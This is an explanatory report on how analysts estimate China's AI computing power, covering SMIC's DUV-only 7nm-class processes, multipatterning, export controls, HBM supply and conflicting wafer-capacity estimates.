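# Estimating China's AI computing power: SMIC's 7nm-class chips, the lack of EUV lithography, and the gap with the United States

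## Background: how AI chips are made and how their output is added up

China's AI computing power is the amount of arithmetic that the AI chips in Chinese hands can perform. Nobody publishes the figure, so analysts estimate it from the number of chips that Chinese companies can make and the speed of each one. They usually state the result as a gap, meaning how many times more computing power American companies have, or add in a year. Published estimates of this gap range from about 5 times to more than 25 times. The question is how large the gap is and how much of it comes from China's lack of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits and which Chinese chipmakers cannot buy.

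Computing power attracts this attention because outsiders can, in principle, count it. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) name data, algorithms and computing power as the technical inputs to AI, and write that computing power can be "easily measured, reported, and verified". Unlike data and algorithms, which are easy to copy, chips are physical objects, and only a few firms can design and make the best ones. But easy verification depends on owners being willing to report what they have, and the Chinese companies at issue mostly are not, so outsiders have to estimate their computing power.

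Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. Training an AI model takes a total number of FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). One PFLOPS is 10^15 FLOP/s. The speed depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Huawei's Ascend 950DT runs at about 1 PFLOPS on 8-bit numbers and 2 PFLOPS on 4-bit numbers, so comparing two chips means little unless both figures use the same format. Estimates of a country's computing power also differ in whether they give a stock, meaning everything installed at a certain date, or a flow, meaning what the country makes or acquires in a year.

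### From wafer to finished chip

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon about 30 centimetres across. The factory builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer and then cuts it into rectangles called dies. Engineers measure a factory's capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it begins to process each month. Yield is the share of dies that work. A wafer produces fewer working chips when the dies are larger, because fewer fit on it and each one is more likely to contain a defect.

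Lithography is the printing step in chipmaking. A machine uses light to project a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and other machines then etch the pattern into the material below. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while EUV machines use 13.5 nanometres and can draw much finer lines in a single exposure. A factory with only DUV machines can still make dense circuits by printing one layer in several passes, which is called multipatterning, but this takes longer and adds chances of error.

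A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technique. The nanometre figure in a node's name once referred to a length on the chip but is now only a label. Here, "7nm-class" means that transistors are packed about as densely as on the 7nm node that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, brought into production in 2018. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC has two successive processes in or near this class, N+2 and N+3, and uses only DUV lithography machines for both.

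The word "chip" can mean one die or the whole device that a customer buys, and this difference alone can double or halve a count. The research organisation Epoch AI, in its 2026 analysis of Huawei's chip production, describes a device with one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them. Each stack is a pile of memory dies that stores data and feeds it to the logic dies. Logic and memory both rest on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, which carries thousands of short connections between them. Assembling these parts is called packaging, and it has its own yield because some assembled devices fail.

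Packaging matters more than it used to because a single logic die cannot be larger than about 850 square millimetres. Designers who want a bigger chip must join multiple dies. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, combines two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM. From here on, "chip" means the finished package.

### The companies

Several firms divide the work on each side.

| Step | China | The comparison |
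|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Huawei (the Ascend line) | Nvidia |
| Logic dies | SMIC | TSMC |
| High-bandwidth memory | CXMT, and the smaller XMC | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |

The chips in the "American" column are therefore American mainly because American companies design them. A Taiwanese company makes Nvidia's dies, and much of its memory comes from South Korea. Analysts are comparing two supply chains more than production within two countries.

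Huawei usually stands in for China because it has the largest share of the Chinese market among domestic designers, but it is not SMIC's only customer. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's limited 7nm-class capacity a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than the ability to design them. Estimating Huawei's AI chip output from SMIC's advanced wafers therefore also requires guessing how SMIC divides those wafers among its customers, and how many go to phone processors.

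A Chinese chip may also contain foreign parts. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Huawei had circumvented US controls in 2024 by obtaining roughly $500 million worth of TSMC's 7nm wafers through another company, Sophgo. The number of Ascend chips sold in 2025 is therefore poor evidence of what Chinese factories could make that year, and any estimate of domestic capacity has to exclude the foreign dies and memory.

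### The export controls

The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines. ASML's *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) confirms that their sale to China has been restricted since 2019, and DutchNews.nl (2026) traces the block to American pressure during the first Trump administration. Anonymous US officials have since accused ASML of exporting EUV-related equipment. ASML denies this, and the officials declined to give Bloomberg evidence.

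China did, however, go on buying DUV machines for years. In March 2023 the Dutch government announced that it would require export licences for the most advanced immersion DUV systems, which ASML took to mean its NXT:2000i and later models. The controls began that September. A year later the Dutch government took over from Washington the licensing of two older models, the 1970i and 1980i, as ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) explains. These licences govern new deliveries and do not remove the machines already in Chinese factories. SMIC makes its 7nm-class chips on DUV machines.

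On 7 October 2022, the United States introduced export controls on both chips and chipmaking in China. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), a release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control arm, sets out the terms. Exporters now needed a licence to send China advanced AI chips or to supply any factory there that made logic chips with non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below. For Chinese-owned factories, the Bureau would presume denial. SMIC's 7nm-class production falls well within the 16/14nm limit. The licence requirement also covered factories making DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM, at a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less.

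On 17 October 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security changed its test for which chips fall under export controls. The 2022 test had included interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, so fast chips with slower links could fall outside the controls. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced that the Bureau would drop this parameter and add a threshold for performance density to the existing one for total performance. The same package extended controls to more kinds of manufacturing equipment and required licences for sales of controlled chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

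Memory came under US export controls last. On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and 24 types of manufacturing equipment in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). The Bureau's legal text, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), took effect the same day but gave exporters until 31 December to comply with the HBM provisions. Chinese buyers had already begun stockpiling HBM. Epoch AI estimates their stockpile from the last months of 2024 at roughly 13 million stacks, some of which were still going into Ascend chips in 2026.

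The Trump administration issued the newest rules on 16 November 2026 to restrict remote use of advanced American chips, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). The rules affect what Chinese companies can rent in data centres abroad, which is separate from what China can make.

### The sum

Estimates of production differ in their inputs much more than in their structure. Nearly all of them amount to some version of this calculation, though many skip a step or take it from someone else:

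**Chips** = the smaller of (wafers × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ logic dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip), × packaging yield

**Computing power** = chips × FLOP/s per chip

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose a chip needs two logic dies and eight memory stacks, and a factory processes 10,000 wafers with 60 dies on each. If half the dies work, there are 300,000 good ones, enough for 150,000 chips. Suppose also that the designer can get only 800,000 memory stacks. Those are enough for 100,000 chips, so memory limits production. A packaging yield of 80% leaves 80,000 finished chips, which at 1 PFLOPS each total 80,000 PFLOPS.

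If the die yield rises from 50% to 70%, output does not change, because the factory has no memory for the extra logic dies. If the yield falls to 30%, logic becomes the limit, with enough dies for 90,000 chips, of which 72,000 remain after packaging. A dispute about SMIC's yield can therefore matter a lot or not at all, depending on how much memory the analyst thinks Huawei has. Epoch AI assumes in its forecasts to 2028 that HBM is the limit throughout. It acknowledges that if logic or packaging is the limit instead, its figures for output from domestic memory are upper bounds.

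The sum also has to be done separately for each chip model. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, for example, appears to use slower, more plentiful memory instead of HBM, so an HBM shortage would not limit how many can be made.

The lack of EUV machines affects three terms in the estimate: the wafer count, because extra printing passes take up machine time; die yield, because each added pass can introduce defects; and FLOP/s per chip, because transistors sit further apart than on the best Taiwanese nodes. HBM supply depends instead on the 2024 export control and on how fast CXMT can expand. In a year when memory limits production, EUV machines at SMIC would make each Ascend chip faster but would not increase the number of chips. Lithography therefore cannot explain the whole gap.

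Users get even less computing power from the chips in practice. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips reach on a real workload, and it falls whenever their arithmetic units are idle while waiting for data. At 30% utilisation, the chips in the example would deliver 24,000 of their 80,000 PFLOPS. Most published estimates of the gap compare peak speeds and leave out utilisation. Epoch AI thinks this favours Huawei, whose software is less mature than Nvidia's.

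### What analysts can see, and how errors build up

The best evidence is about individual chips. Huawei publishes speeds and memory sizes for the Ascend line, and laboratories can buy a device and cut it open. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports on a teardown of a Huawei phone processor that SMIC made on its N+3 process. It showed that SMIC was still increasing transistor density, though the chip was much less efficient than its foreign peers. A teardown is good evidence about the manufacturing process, but it cannot show how many dies SMIC discarded for each one that worked.

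Company accounts and trade data give a partial view of volume. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 90.8% of it from China, according to Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. But that total covers everything SMIC sells, including many products unrelated to 7nm-class logic. Epoch AI estimates smuggled HBM from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative.

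Capacity, yield and allocation are inferences. For example, Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages work and that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM output in 2026. Timing is also a matter of judgement. Epoch AI treats the available figures for CXMT's capacity as year-end rates and allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip. Together, these two choices cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from domestic memory to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. The American side of the ratio is firmer but also depends on assumptions. Epoch AI assumes in its production forecasts that Nvidia consumes 52% of the world's HBM in 2026.

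Because the terms are multiplied together, their errors multiply too. An analyst who estimates a yield of 50% but would not be surprised by 33% or 75% is uncertain by a factor of 1.5. If three terms are each wrong by that factor in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4. The true number behind an estimate of 500,000 chips could then be as low as about 150,000 or as high as about 1.7 million.

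That is the bad case, since independent errors partly cancel. Three independent uncertainties of this size would typically combine to a factor of about two. But analysts borrow inputs from one another, so two estimates may agree only because they share a source. Epoch AI, for example, takes its wafer figures for CXMT from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, and any error in those figures would also affect other estimates that use them.

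## Printing 7nm-class circuits without EUV

SMIC prints its 7nm-class chips with 193-nanometre light. That wavelength is about six times the spacing of the chips' tightest wires, so the densest layers need multipatterning, in which a layer is printed in several passes. The number of passes depends on the finest pattern the machine can print in a single pass.

### What one exposure can print

Chipmakers describe a pattern of lines by its pitch, the distance from one line to the same point on the next. Half the pitch is roughly the width of one line. The smallest half-pitch that a machine can print in a single exposure follows from a standard formula in optics:

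half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the machine's optics can gather and focus. Finer patterns spread light more as it passes through them, so optics that gather a wider cone can reproduce smaller details. The aperture cannot exceed 1 in air, but immersion DUV machines raise it to 1.35 by holding a film of water between the lens and the wafer. The factor k1 covers everything else, including the light-sensitive coating and the angle of the illumination. Engineers can lower k1, but not below 0.25 for evenly spaced lines.

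For immersion DUV, dividing the 193 nm wavelength by the numerical aperture of 1.35 gives 143 nm. At the k1 floor of 0.25, the half-pitch is about 36 nm and the pitch about 71 nm. Factories need some margin, and a k1 of 0.28 gives a half-pitch of 40 nm and a pitch of 80 nm. SMIC's chips fit the 80 nm pitch. In SemiAnalysis's teardown of the Kirin 9030, Huawei's N+3 phone processor, three wiring layers have pitches of 80 to 82 nm (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*). According to the article, leading-edge nodes place such layers at the limit of a single DUV exposure.

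For EUV, 13.5 ÷ 0.33 gives 41 nm. Even with a k1 of 0.4, which is easy to achieve, the half-pitch is about 16 nm and the pitch about 33 nm. EUV light has a wavelength 14 times shorter than DUV light, but at equal k1 the resolution improves only 3.5-fold, because EUV machines must use mirrors instead of lenses and gather a much narrower cone of light.

The tightest wires on N+3 have a pitch of 32.5 nm. That is about the smallest pitch an EUV machine can print in one exposure, and less than half the smallest pitch an immersion DUV machine can.

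### Multipatterning, step by step

The simplest way past the limit is to split a layer's pattern between two masks, the plates that carry the design. If a layer needs lines at a 40 nm pitch, the factory first prints every second line, at an 80 nm pitch, and etches those lines into a hard layer underneath. It then coats the wafer again, prints the missing lines with the second mask, and etches once more. This method, called litho-etch-litho-etch, is vulnerable to misalignment. If the lines are 20 nm wide and the second mask lands 4 nm off target, the gaps alternate between 16 and 24 nm instead of all being 20 nm, and the wires on either side of a narrow gap are more likely to short-circuit.

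Self-aligned double patterning avoids that error by printing the lines with only one exposure:

1. The factory prints temporary "core" lines at an 80 nm pitch.
2. It coats everything with a thin film.
3. It etches the film straight down, which removes it from flat surfaces but leaves it standing on both sides of each core line.
4. It removes the core lines. Each one leaves two thin walls behind, so the walls have a pitch of 40 nm.
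5. It etches the pattern of the walls into the layer below.

For quadruple patterning, the factory uses those walls as new core lines and repeats the last four steps, which halves the pitch again. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC uses this method to make N+3's fins, the thin upright ridges of silicon that carry current through each transistor. Core lines at a 128 nm pitch would become walls at 64 nm and then fins at 32 nm. The evidence is the spacing of the finished fins in the processor cores, where the distance between pairs alternates between 78 and 88 nm. Core lines with two different spacings could also produce that pattern, but a single 32 nm grid explains both these fins and the ones in nearby memory cells.

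The tightest wires need quadruple patterning too. To make a 32.5 nm pitch with double patterning, SMIC would have to print core lines at a 65 nm pitch, which means a k1 of 0.23, below the limit. With quadruple patterning, the core lines can be at a 130 nm pitch, which is easy to print. The teardown found wires that alternate in width between roughly 21.5 and 24 nm, which is consistent with this method. The next two wiring layers, with pitches of 38 and 40 nm, are consistent with double patterning. But a 38 nm pitch implies a k1 of about 0.27, so SMIC can barely shrink that layer further without adding steps.

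These methods produce long parallel lines, but a circuit needs lines that stop and start. The factory therefore cuts the lines using more masks, each with its own exposure and etch. This brings back the alignment problem, because each cut must hit its own line without touching the next, which is about 32 nm away on N+3's densest layers.

### Fewer wafers and longer waits

Each extra exposure uses time on a lithography machine. Suppose a hypothetical chip has 30 printed layers and every exposure takes equally long. If ten of the layers need three exposures each instead of one, the total rises from 30 exposures to 50, and the same machines can process only 60% as many wafers. The extra exposures also require more etching, coating and cleaning equipment. A factory can make up for the loss by buying more machines, so the effect on China's output depends on how many lithography machines SMIC has.

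Multipatterning also lengthens production. SMIC appears to take about twice as long as TSMC to process a 7nm-class wafer, and somewhat less than twice as long to deliver a finished chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, the bank JPMorgan estimates that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from wafer start to finished package, against around three months for similar nodes at TSMC. The three-month figure appears to cover only the wafer, so this comparison probably exaggerates the difference. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* splits JPMorgan's eight months into six for the wafer and two for packaging. For TSMC's 7nm-class nodes, it gives 90 to 100 days for the wafer and another 30 to 60 for advanced packaging, or four to five months in total.

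DUV alone cannot explain the delay either. TSMC's original 7nm process also relied on multipatterning, but 3DTested notes that it took far less time. The article suggests that SMIC may have fewer high-end lithography machines, slower tools or less automation.

A long production time does not by itself reduce annual output. A factory that starts 20,000 wafers every month will finish 20,000 a month, whether each one takes three months or eight. The delay matters when capacity is growing. Suppose a factory's monthly wafer starts grow by 500 every month and reach 20,000 in January. It starts 273,000 wafers that year. But with an eight-month delay, the chips it delivers that year come from the 225,000 wafers started from the previous May through April. An analyst who multiplies the year's wafer starts by chips per wafer would overstate deliveries by about a fifth. With a five-month delay, the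 overstatement is about an eighth.

Slow production also slows improvement, because engineers who change a step to reduce defects have to wait for finished wafers to learn whether the change worked. At SMIC, that apparently takes up to six months.

### EUV is not required for 7nm

TSMC's first 7nm processes, N7 and N7P, used only DUV machines. TSMC introduced EUV in the later N7+ and N6, where it simplified the most critical layers, as 3DTested recounts. SMIC was therefore using an approach that TSMC had already shown to work. Heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* repeats a claim that SMIC's N+2 is a close copy of N7. Because 7nm production did not require EUV, SMIC's 7nm chips do not prove that it has got around the need for EUV.

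EUV matters more at 5nm and below, because more layers become too fine for double patterning. Ahmad and Wagner outline the changes SMIC would need to make for a future N+4 process to match the density of N5, TSMC's first 5nm process. The third wiring layer would shrink from 40 to about 35 nm and would need quadruple patterning. The second would probably need it too, unless SMIC spaced those wires much further apart and accepted less freedom in routing them. The process could have three wiring layers with quadruple patterning instead of one. Ahmad and Wagner consider each change plausible on its own, and note that Intel reached a similar spacing between transistor gates without EUV. But SMIC would have to make all the changes work together, at higher cost and with less margin for error.

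Huawei describes the limit more strictly. Writing on the company's behalf, Tingbo He (2026) says in *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* that shrinking past the 7nm node "requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which cannot be accessed". This is too strong as a claim about physics, because quadruple patterning can go past 7nm without EUV. It is more believable as a claim that doing so isn't worthwhile, though Huawei has an interest in saying this, since the article promotes its alternative of stacking circuits in layers. An estimate of computing power should therefore assume that, without EUV, chips become progressively more expensive to produce as they get denser, rather than that DUV stops working at a particular node.

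### What the teardowns found

SMIC's first 7nm chips reached the market in 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *US sanctions freeze Huawei's Ascend AI chips on older 7nm process node*. The process attracted much wider attention in 2023, when Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro phone with the new Kirin 9000S processor. The reverse-engineering firm TechInsights measured the spacing of the chip's gates, fins and lowest wires and found it tighter than on SMIC's 14nm process but looser than on 5nm chips. It concluded that SMIC had used its 7nm N+2 process. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro* describes N+2 as the most advanced process without EUV that the firm had seen a Chinese foundry use commercially.

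The change was a step backwards for Huawei. TSMC had made the previous chip, the Kirin 9000, on its 5nm process until US controls cut Huawei off in late 2020. The 9000S had almost the same area, 107 square millimetres against 105, but its process was less dense, so Huawei could fit less into it. Among other cuts, Huawei reduced the part of the chip that runs AI models from three cores to two, which Ahmad and Wagner think it did to save area. A smaller third core returned with N+3.

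N+3 appeared in the Kirin 9030 in late 2025. Observers disagreed at first about whether SMIC had made the chip on a 5nm process, a 6nm process or an improved N+2, according to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified N+3 as a more scaled version of SMIC's 7nm technology, but "significantly less scaled" than commercial 5nm. SemiAnalysis then cut the chip open and measured it under an electron microscope, alongside a MediaTek phone chip that TSMC had made on N6. The comparison is useful because N6 has a similar density but TSMC could use EUV to make it.

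| Dimension (nm) | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 | 57 | 57 |
| Cell height | 252 | 228 | 240 |
| First wiring layer, pitch | 40 | 32.5 | 40 |
| Second wiring layer, pitch | 42 | 38 | 57 |
| Third wiring layer, pitch | 42 | 40 | 40 |

The N+3 column and the cell heights come directly from Ahmad and Wagner, and several other values follow from the percentage changes they report. Gate pitch is the distance between neighbouring gates, the strips that switch transistors on and off. Designers build circuits from rows of standard blocks called cells, and cell height is the height of one row.

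In the table, all three N+2 wiring layers have pitches of at least 40 nm, so double patterning is enough. The first layer on N+3 falls below that limit and needs quadruple patterning. TSMC's N6 reaches nearly the same density with wires far enough apart to avoid quadruple patterning in those layers. N+3 has 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, against 107.7 million for N6. The two have the same gate pitch, so N+3's 5% advantage comes from its shorter cells. SMIC shortened them partly by placing the electrical contact directly above the working part of the transistor, which N6 does not do.

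The spacing of SMIC's tightest wires attracted headlines. At 32.5 nm, it is smaller than the 36 nm spacing in chips that Intel ships on 18A, its most advanced process. Ahmad and Wagner call their own headline comparison true but cherry-picked. Intel routes power through the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front, so it has less need to pack them tightly. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* likewise concludes that the figure does not make N+3 competitive with 18A or with TSMC's newest nodes.

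### The efficiency gap

N+3 looks weaker when judged by a chip's speed and power use. One of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work than the Kirin 9030's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, which makes it more than five times as efficient. Even Apple's M1, from 2020, has a core that is 57% faster than the Kirin's fastest core at about the same power.

Ahmad and Wagner acknowledge that these comparisons reflect two differences between the chips. Apple uses denser TSMC nodes whose transistors run faster at a given voltage, and its core designs are several generations ahead of Huawei's. Separating the two effects would require testing the same design on N+3 and on a TSMC node, and nobody has published such a test. The fivefold gap therefore cannot be attributed to the lack of EUV alone.

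Comparing the Kirin 9030 with the previous chip, the 9020, gives a rough idea of how much SMIC improved from N+2 to N+3. The 9030's mid-sized processor cores are 22% smaller, with almost the same architecture. Its smallest cores do 45% more integer work per unit of energy, but its mid-sized cores do 7% less.

A graphics processor has many units that work in parallel, so it resembles an AI chip more closely than a general-purpose core does. The 9030's graphics processor was 70% to 79% faster than its predecessor in two tests, roughly as expected from 50% more units and an 11% higher clock speed. Current flagship phones were still about two and a half times faster than the 9030 in one of those tests and three times faster in the other. SMIC's denser process gave Huawei room for more parallel units, and AI chips should benefit in the same way.

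SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend 950PR AI chip on N+3, according to Tom's Hardware. Ascend dies should therefore have the same density as the phone chips, but their yield may be lower because they are much larger. Rajesh Krishnamurthy, a TechInsights analyst quoted by 3DTested, expects "significant yield challenges" on N+3 because of its tight wiring. TrendForce (2025) reports a similar doubt from Taiwan's Commercial Times, published months before the Kirin 9030 appeared. Both are expectations rather than measured yields.

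### Counting transistors

Nvidia's Rubin chips use TSMC's N3P process, which packs about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre. Epoch AI compares this with 113 million for SMIC's N+3. With equal die areas and equally good designs, an Nvidia chip would have about twice as many transistors for arithmetic.

Huawei's density figure for 2025 is 155 million transistors per square millimetre, which would reduce the gap with N3P (224 million) to a factor of about 1.4. The figure is higher because of Huawei's counting method, not stacking, since the Kirin 9030 has only one layer of transistors. Huawei's figure of 238 million for its 2026 phone chip does count two stacked layers. *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (Tingbo He, 2026) calculates density as 2 ÷ (gate pitch × cell height). Using the dimensions SemiAnalysis measured on N+3, this gives 2 ÷ (57 nm × 228 nm),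 or 154 million. The same formula gives 126 million for N+2, and All About Industries quotes He as saying that Huawei went from 126 to 155 million in three years. Huawei's claim is therefore consistent with the dimensions measured in the teardown.

The formula assumes that every gate-wide slot in a row holds two working transistors, but real circuits leave some slots empty to insulate one cell from the next. A NAND gate, a simple logic circuit, has four transistors, which fill two slots, and typically needs a third slot for insulation. Its density is therefore two-thirds of Huawei's figure of 155 million, or about 103 million. SemiAnalysis gets 113 million by taking a weighted average of two common circuits, 60% for the NAND gate and 40% for a larger circuit that stores one bit. According to Huawei's paper, the company's phone chips use only 68% of the available area, which would reduce 155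 million to about 105 million.

Both methods of calculating transistor density are valid, but an estimate has to use the same one for Chinese and American chips. Epoch AI puts the Ascend 950's logic area at about 800 square millimetres. At 113 million transistors per square millimetre, that area holds about 91 billion transistors. At Huawei's figure of 155 million, the same chip would have 124 billion, over a third more.

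### Is N+3 a 7nm or a 5nm process?

Sources differ on how to classify SMIC's N+3 process, and SMIC has published no roadmap that names such nodes. SemiAnalysis calls N+3 a third-generation 7nm process, and heise online compares it to improved 7nm processes. The brokerage Bernstein places it between TSMC's N7 and N5 in *China Semis* (Lin, Ma and Cui, 2026). Epoch AI calls it a 7nm node in one place and a "5–7 nm equivalent" in another. KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, which carries Nikkei Asia reporting, describes 7nm production with performance comparable to 5nm.

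SMIC's N+3 process is closer to 7nm than 5nm in transistor density. It is 5% denser than TSMC's N6, which belongs to the 7nm family. By SemiAnalysis's count, it would need about 138 million transistors per square millimetre to match TSMC's N5, 22% more than it has. The argument for calling it "5nm" is based mostly on its most closely spaced wires and on what sources hope the process will deliver.

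The node label matters in forecasts of chips that do not exist yet. Someone who assumes that N+3 has the density of TSMC's N5 would overestimate the number of transistors on a future Ascend die by 22%, and probably its computing power by a similar amount. The label also changes how far SMIC appears to be behind TSMC, which is seven years if SMIC's 2025 process matches TSMC's 7nm node of 2018, or five if it matches the 5nm node of 2020. It does not affect the many estimates made by multiplying Huawei's published chip speeds by the number of chips.

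The label given to N+3 can also affect the wafer count. Press reports often combine SMIC's 7nm and 5nm capacity in a single number, but some give a figure for 7nm alone. If a report classes N+3 as 5nm, its 7nm-only figure excludes the wafers that SMIC uses for the Ascend 950PR.

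## How many advanced wafers SMIC can make

SMIC publishes its total monthly wafer capacity but not its 7nm-class capacity. Outside estimates of 7nm-class capacity for the end of 2025 and the start of 2026 range from under 20,000 to about 50,000 wafers a month. When the supply of logic dies limits output, this spread alone can change an output estimate by a factor of 2.5.

### What outsiders can count

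Most estimates start by counting lithography machines. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* counts about 180 DUV machines that China imported between 2021 and 2024. An import count does not show which factory received a machine or what it prints, and makers of memory and older logic chips buy the same models. Published counts can also be wrong. Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023) needed a correction because a mistranslation had turned ASML's worldwide yearly production target of 600 machines into a figure for China.

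Toolmakers' accounts are more up to date. China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 14% to 23% between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) report in SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that many key suppliers earn well over 40% of their revenue in China. But a jump in sales can mean that Chinese companies are stockpiling before a new rule takes effect, and tools that reach China through another country may not be recorded as sales to China.

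Satellite photographs can show the size of a factory's cleanroom, the air-filtered hall where the tools stand. The floor area gives an upper limit on capacity, but the photographs don't show how much of it is filled with tools.

Only people inside the industry can say which lines make 7nm-class wafers. Banks and newspapers rely heavily on these sources, but readers cannot check what they said. The sources also tend to pass on targets, which banks and newspapers can then publish alongside current capacity as if the two were equally reliable.

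SMIC's own accounts are reliable, but they divide revenue into smartphones, computers and tablets, consumer electronics, connected devices, and industrial and automotive products, so they don't show how much comes from AI processors. When SMIC mentions AI, it may not mean AI processors. Co-chief executive Zhao Haijun credited AI-related chips for the record third quarter of 2026, but the examples Global Times gave were controllers, specialty memory and BCD chips, a type common in power supplies, none of which are AI processors.

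### The published estimates

Analysts most often quote the series from Patel and colleagues, who call it conservative. Three other sets of figures come from second-hand accounts. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) relays a Nikkei report, Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* quotes a note from the bank UBS, and Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* describes part of a Morgan Stanley report posted on social media.

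| Origin | Date | Wafers a month | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | September 2025 | 45,000 at end of 2025; 60,000 in 2026; 80,000 in 2027 | SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below |
| Nikkei | February 2026 | Under 20,000; target of 100,000 in one to two years | Chinese production at 7nm and 5nm level |
| UBS | Early 2026 | 30,000–50,000 in 2025; 50,000–60,000 in 2026; target of 150,000–160,000 by end of 2027 | "Advanced" factories of several companies |
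| Morgan Stanley | 2025 | 7,000 | SMIC wafers mainly for Ascend |

The UBS figures probably don't measure the same thing as SemiAnalysis's, though they appear to support them. UBS wrote of "capacity expansion", which could mean either the level of capacity or the amount added each year. If the figures are levels, capacity would have to nearly triple during 2027 to reach the target. If they are annual additions, 2025 and 2026 together account for 80,000 to 110,000 wafers, and another year like 2026 would bring the total to between 130,000 and 170,000, around the target. The second reading fits better. Tom's Hardware also takes "advanced" to include 28nm and 22nm. If so, many of the wafers could not be used for Ascend dies.

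The two estimates that conflict most are SemiAnalysis's 45,000 and Nikkei's "under 20,000", which are only a few months apart. Nikkei's figure should be larger, since it covers all of China. Part of the gap may come from comparing capacity with production. TrendForce describes the Nikkei figure as output, while Tom's Hardware describes it as wafer starts. If it is output, it lags wafer starts, because a wafer that SMIC finished in February 2026 may have entered the factory the previous August.

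Another part may be idle equipment. Zhao told analysts that SMIC had bought some key tools in advance but might not yet have the supporting ones, so the tools it had "may not be able to form production lines this year". An estimate based on deliveries would count those tools as capacity. The 45,000 figure is therefore more likely to be too high for usable capacity than too low, despite the "conservative" label.

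SMIC's total capacity provides a rough check on these figures. The company could process 1.1168 million wafers a month in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). That number is in 8-inch equivalents. Production of 7nm-class chips uses 12-inch wafers, which have 2.25 times the area, so the total is about 496,000 12-inch wafers a month. SemiAnalysis's figure of 60,000 for 2026 would be 12% of that. Nikkei's sources also mention a goal of adding 500,000 advanced wafers a month by 2030, which is about as much as SMIC's entire current capacity.

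Zhao expected SMIC to add capacity for around 40,000 12-inch wafers a month during 2026, across all kinds of chips. In August 2025, TrendForce cited a Financial Times report that SMIC planned to double its 7nm capacity in 2026. Doubling from SemiAnalysis's starting point of 45,000 wafers a month would take more than the entire planned increase, while doubling from under 20,000 would take at most about half of it. SemiAnalysis's starting point and the Financial Times's doubling can therefore both be right only if SMIC converts older lines to 7nm or adds capacity that its total leaves out.

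SMIC's capacity has grown at close to the pace Zhao planned. According to AnySilicon, it was 1.078 million 8-inch equivalents a month in the first quarter, so it rose by about 17,000 12-inch wafers a month over the next two quarters. SemiAnalysis's figure for growth during 2026, 15,000 wafers a month, fits within that pace but would account for a large part of the added capacity.

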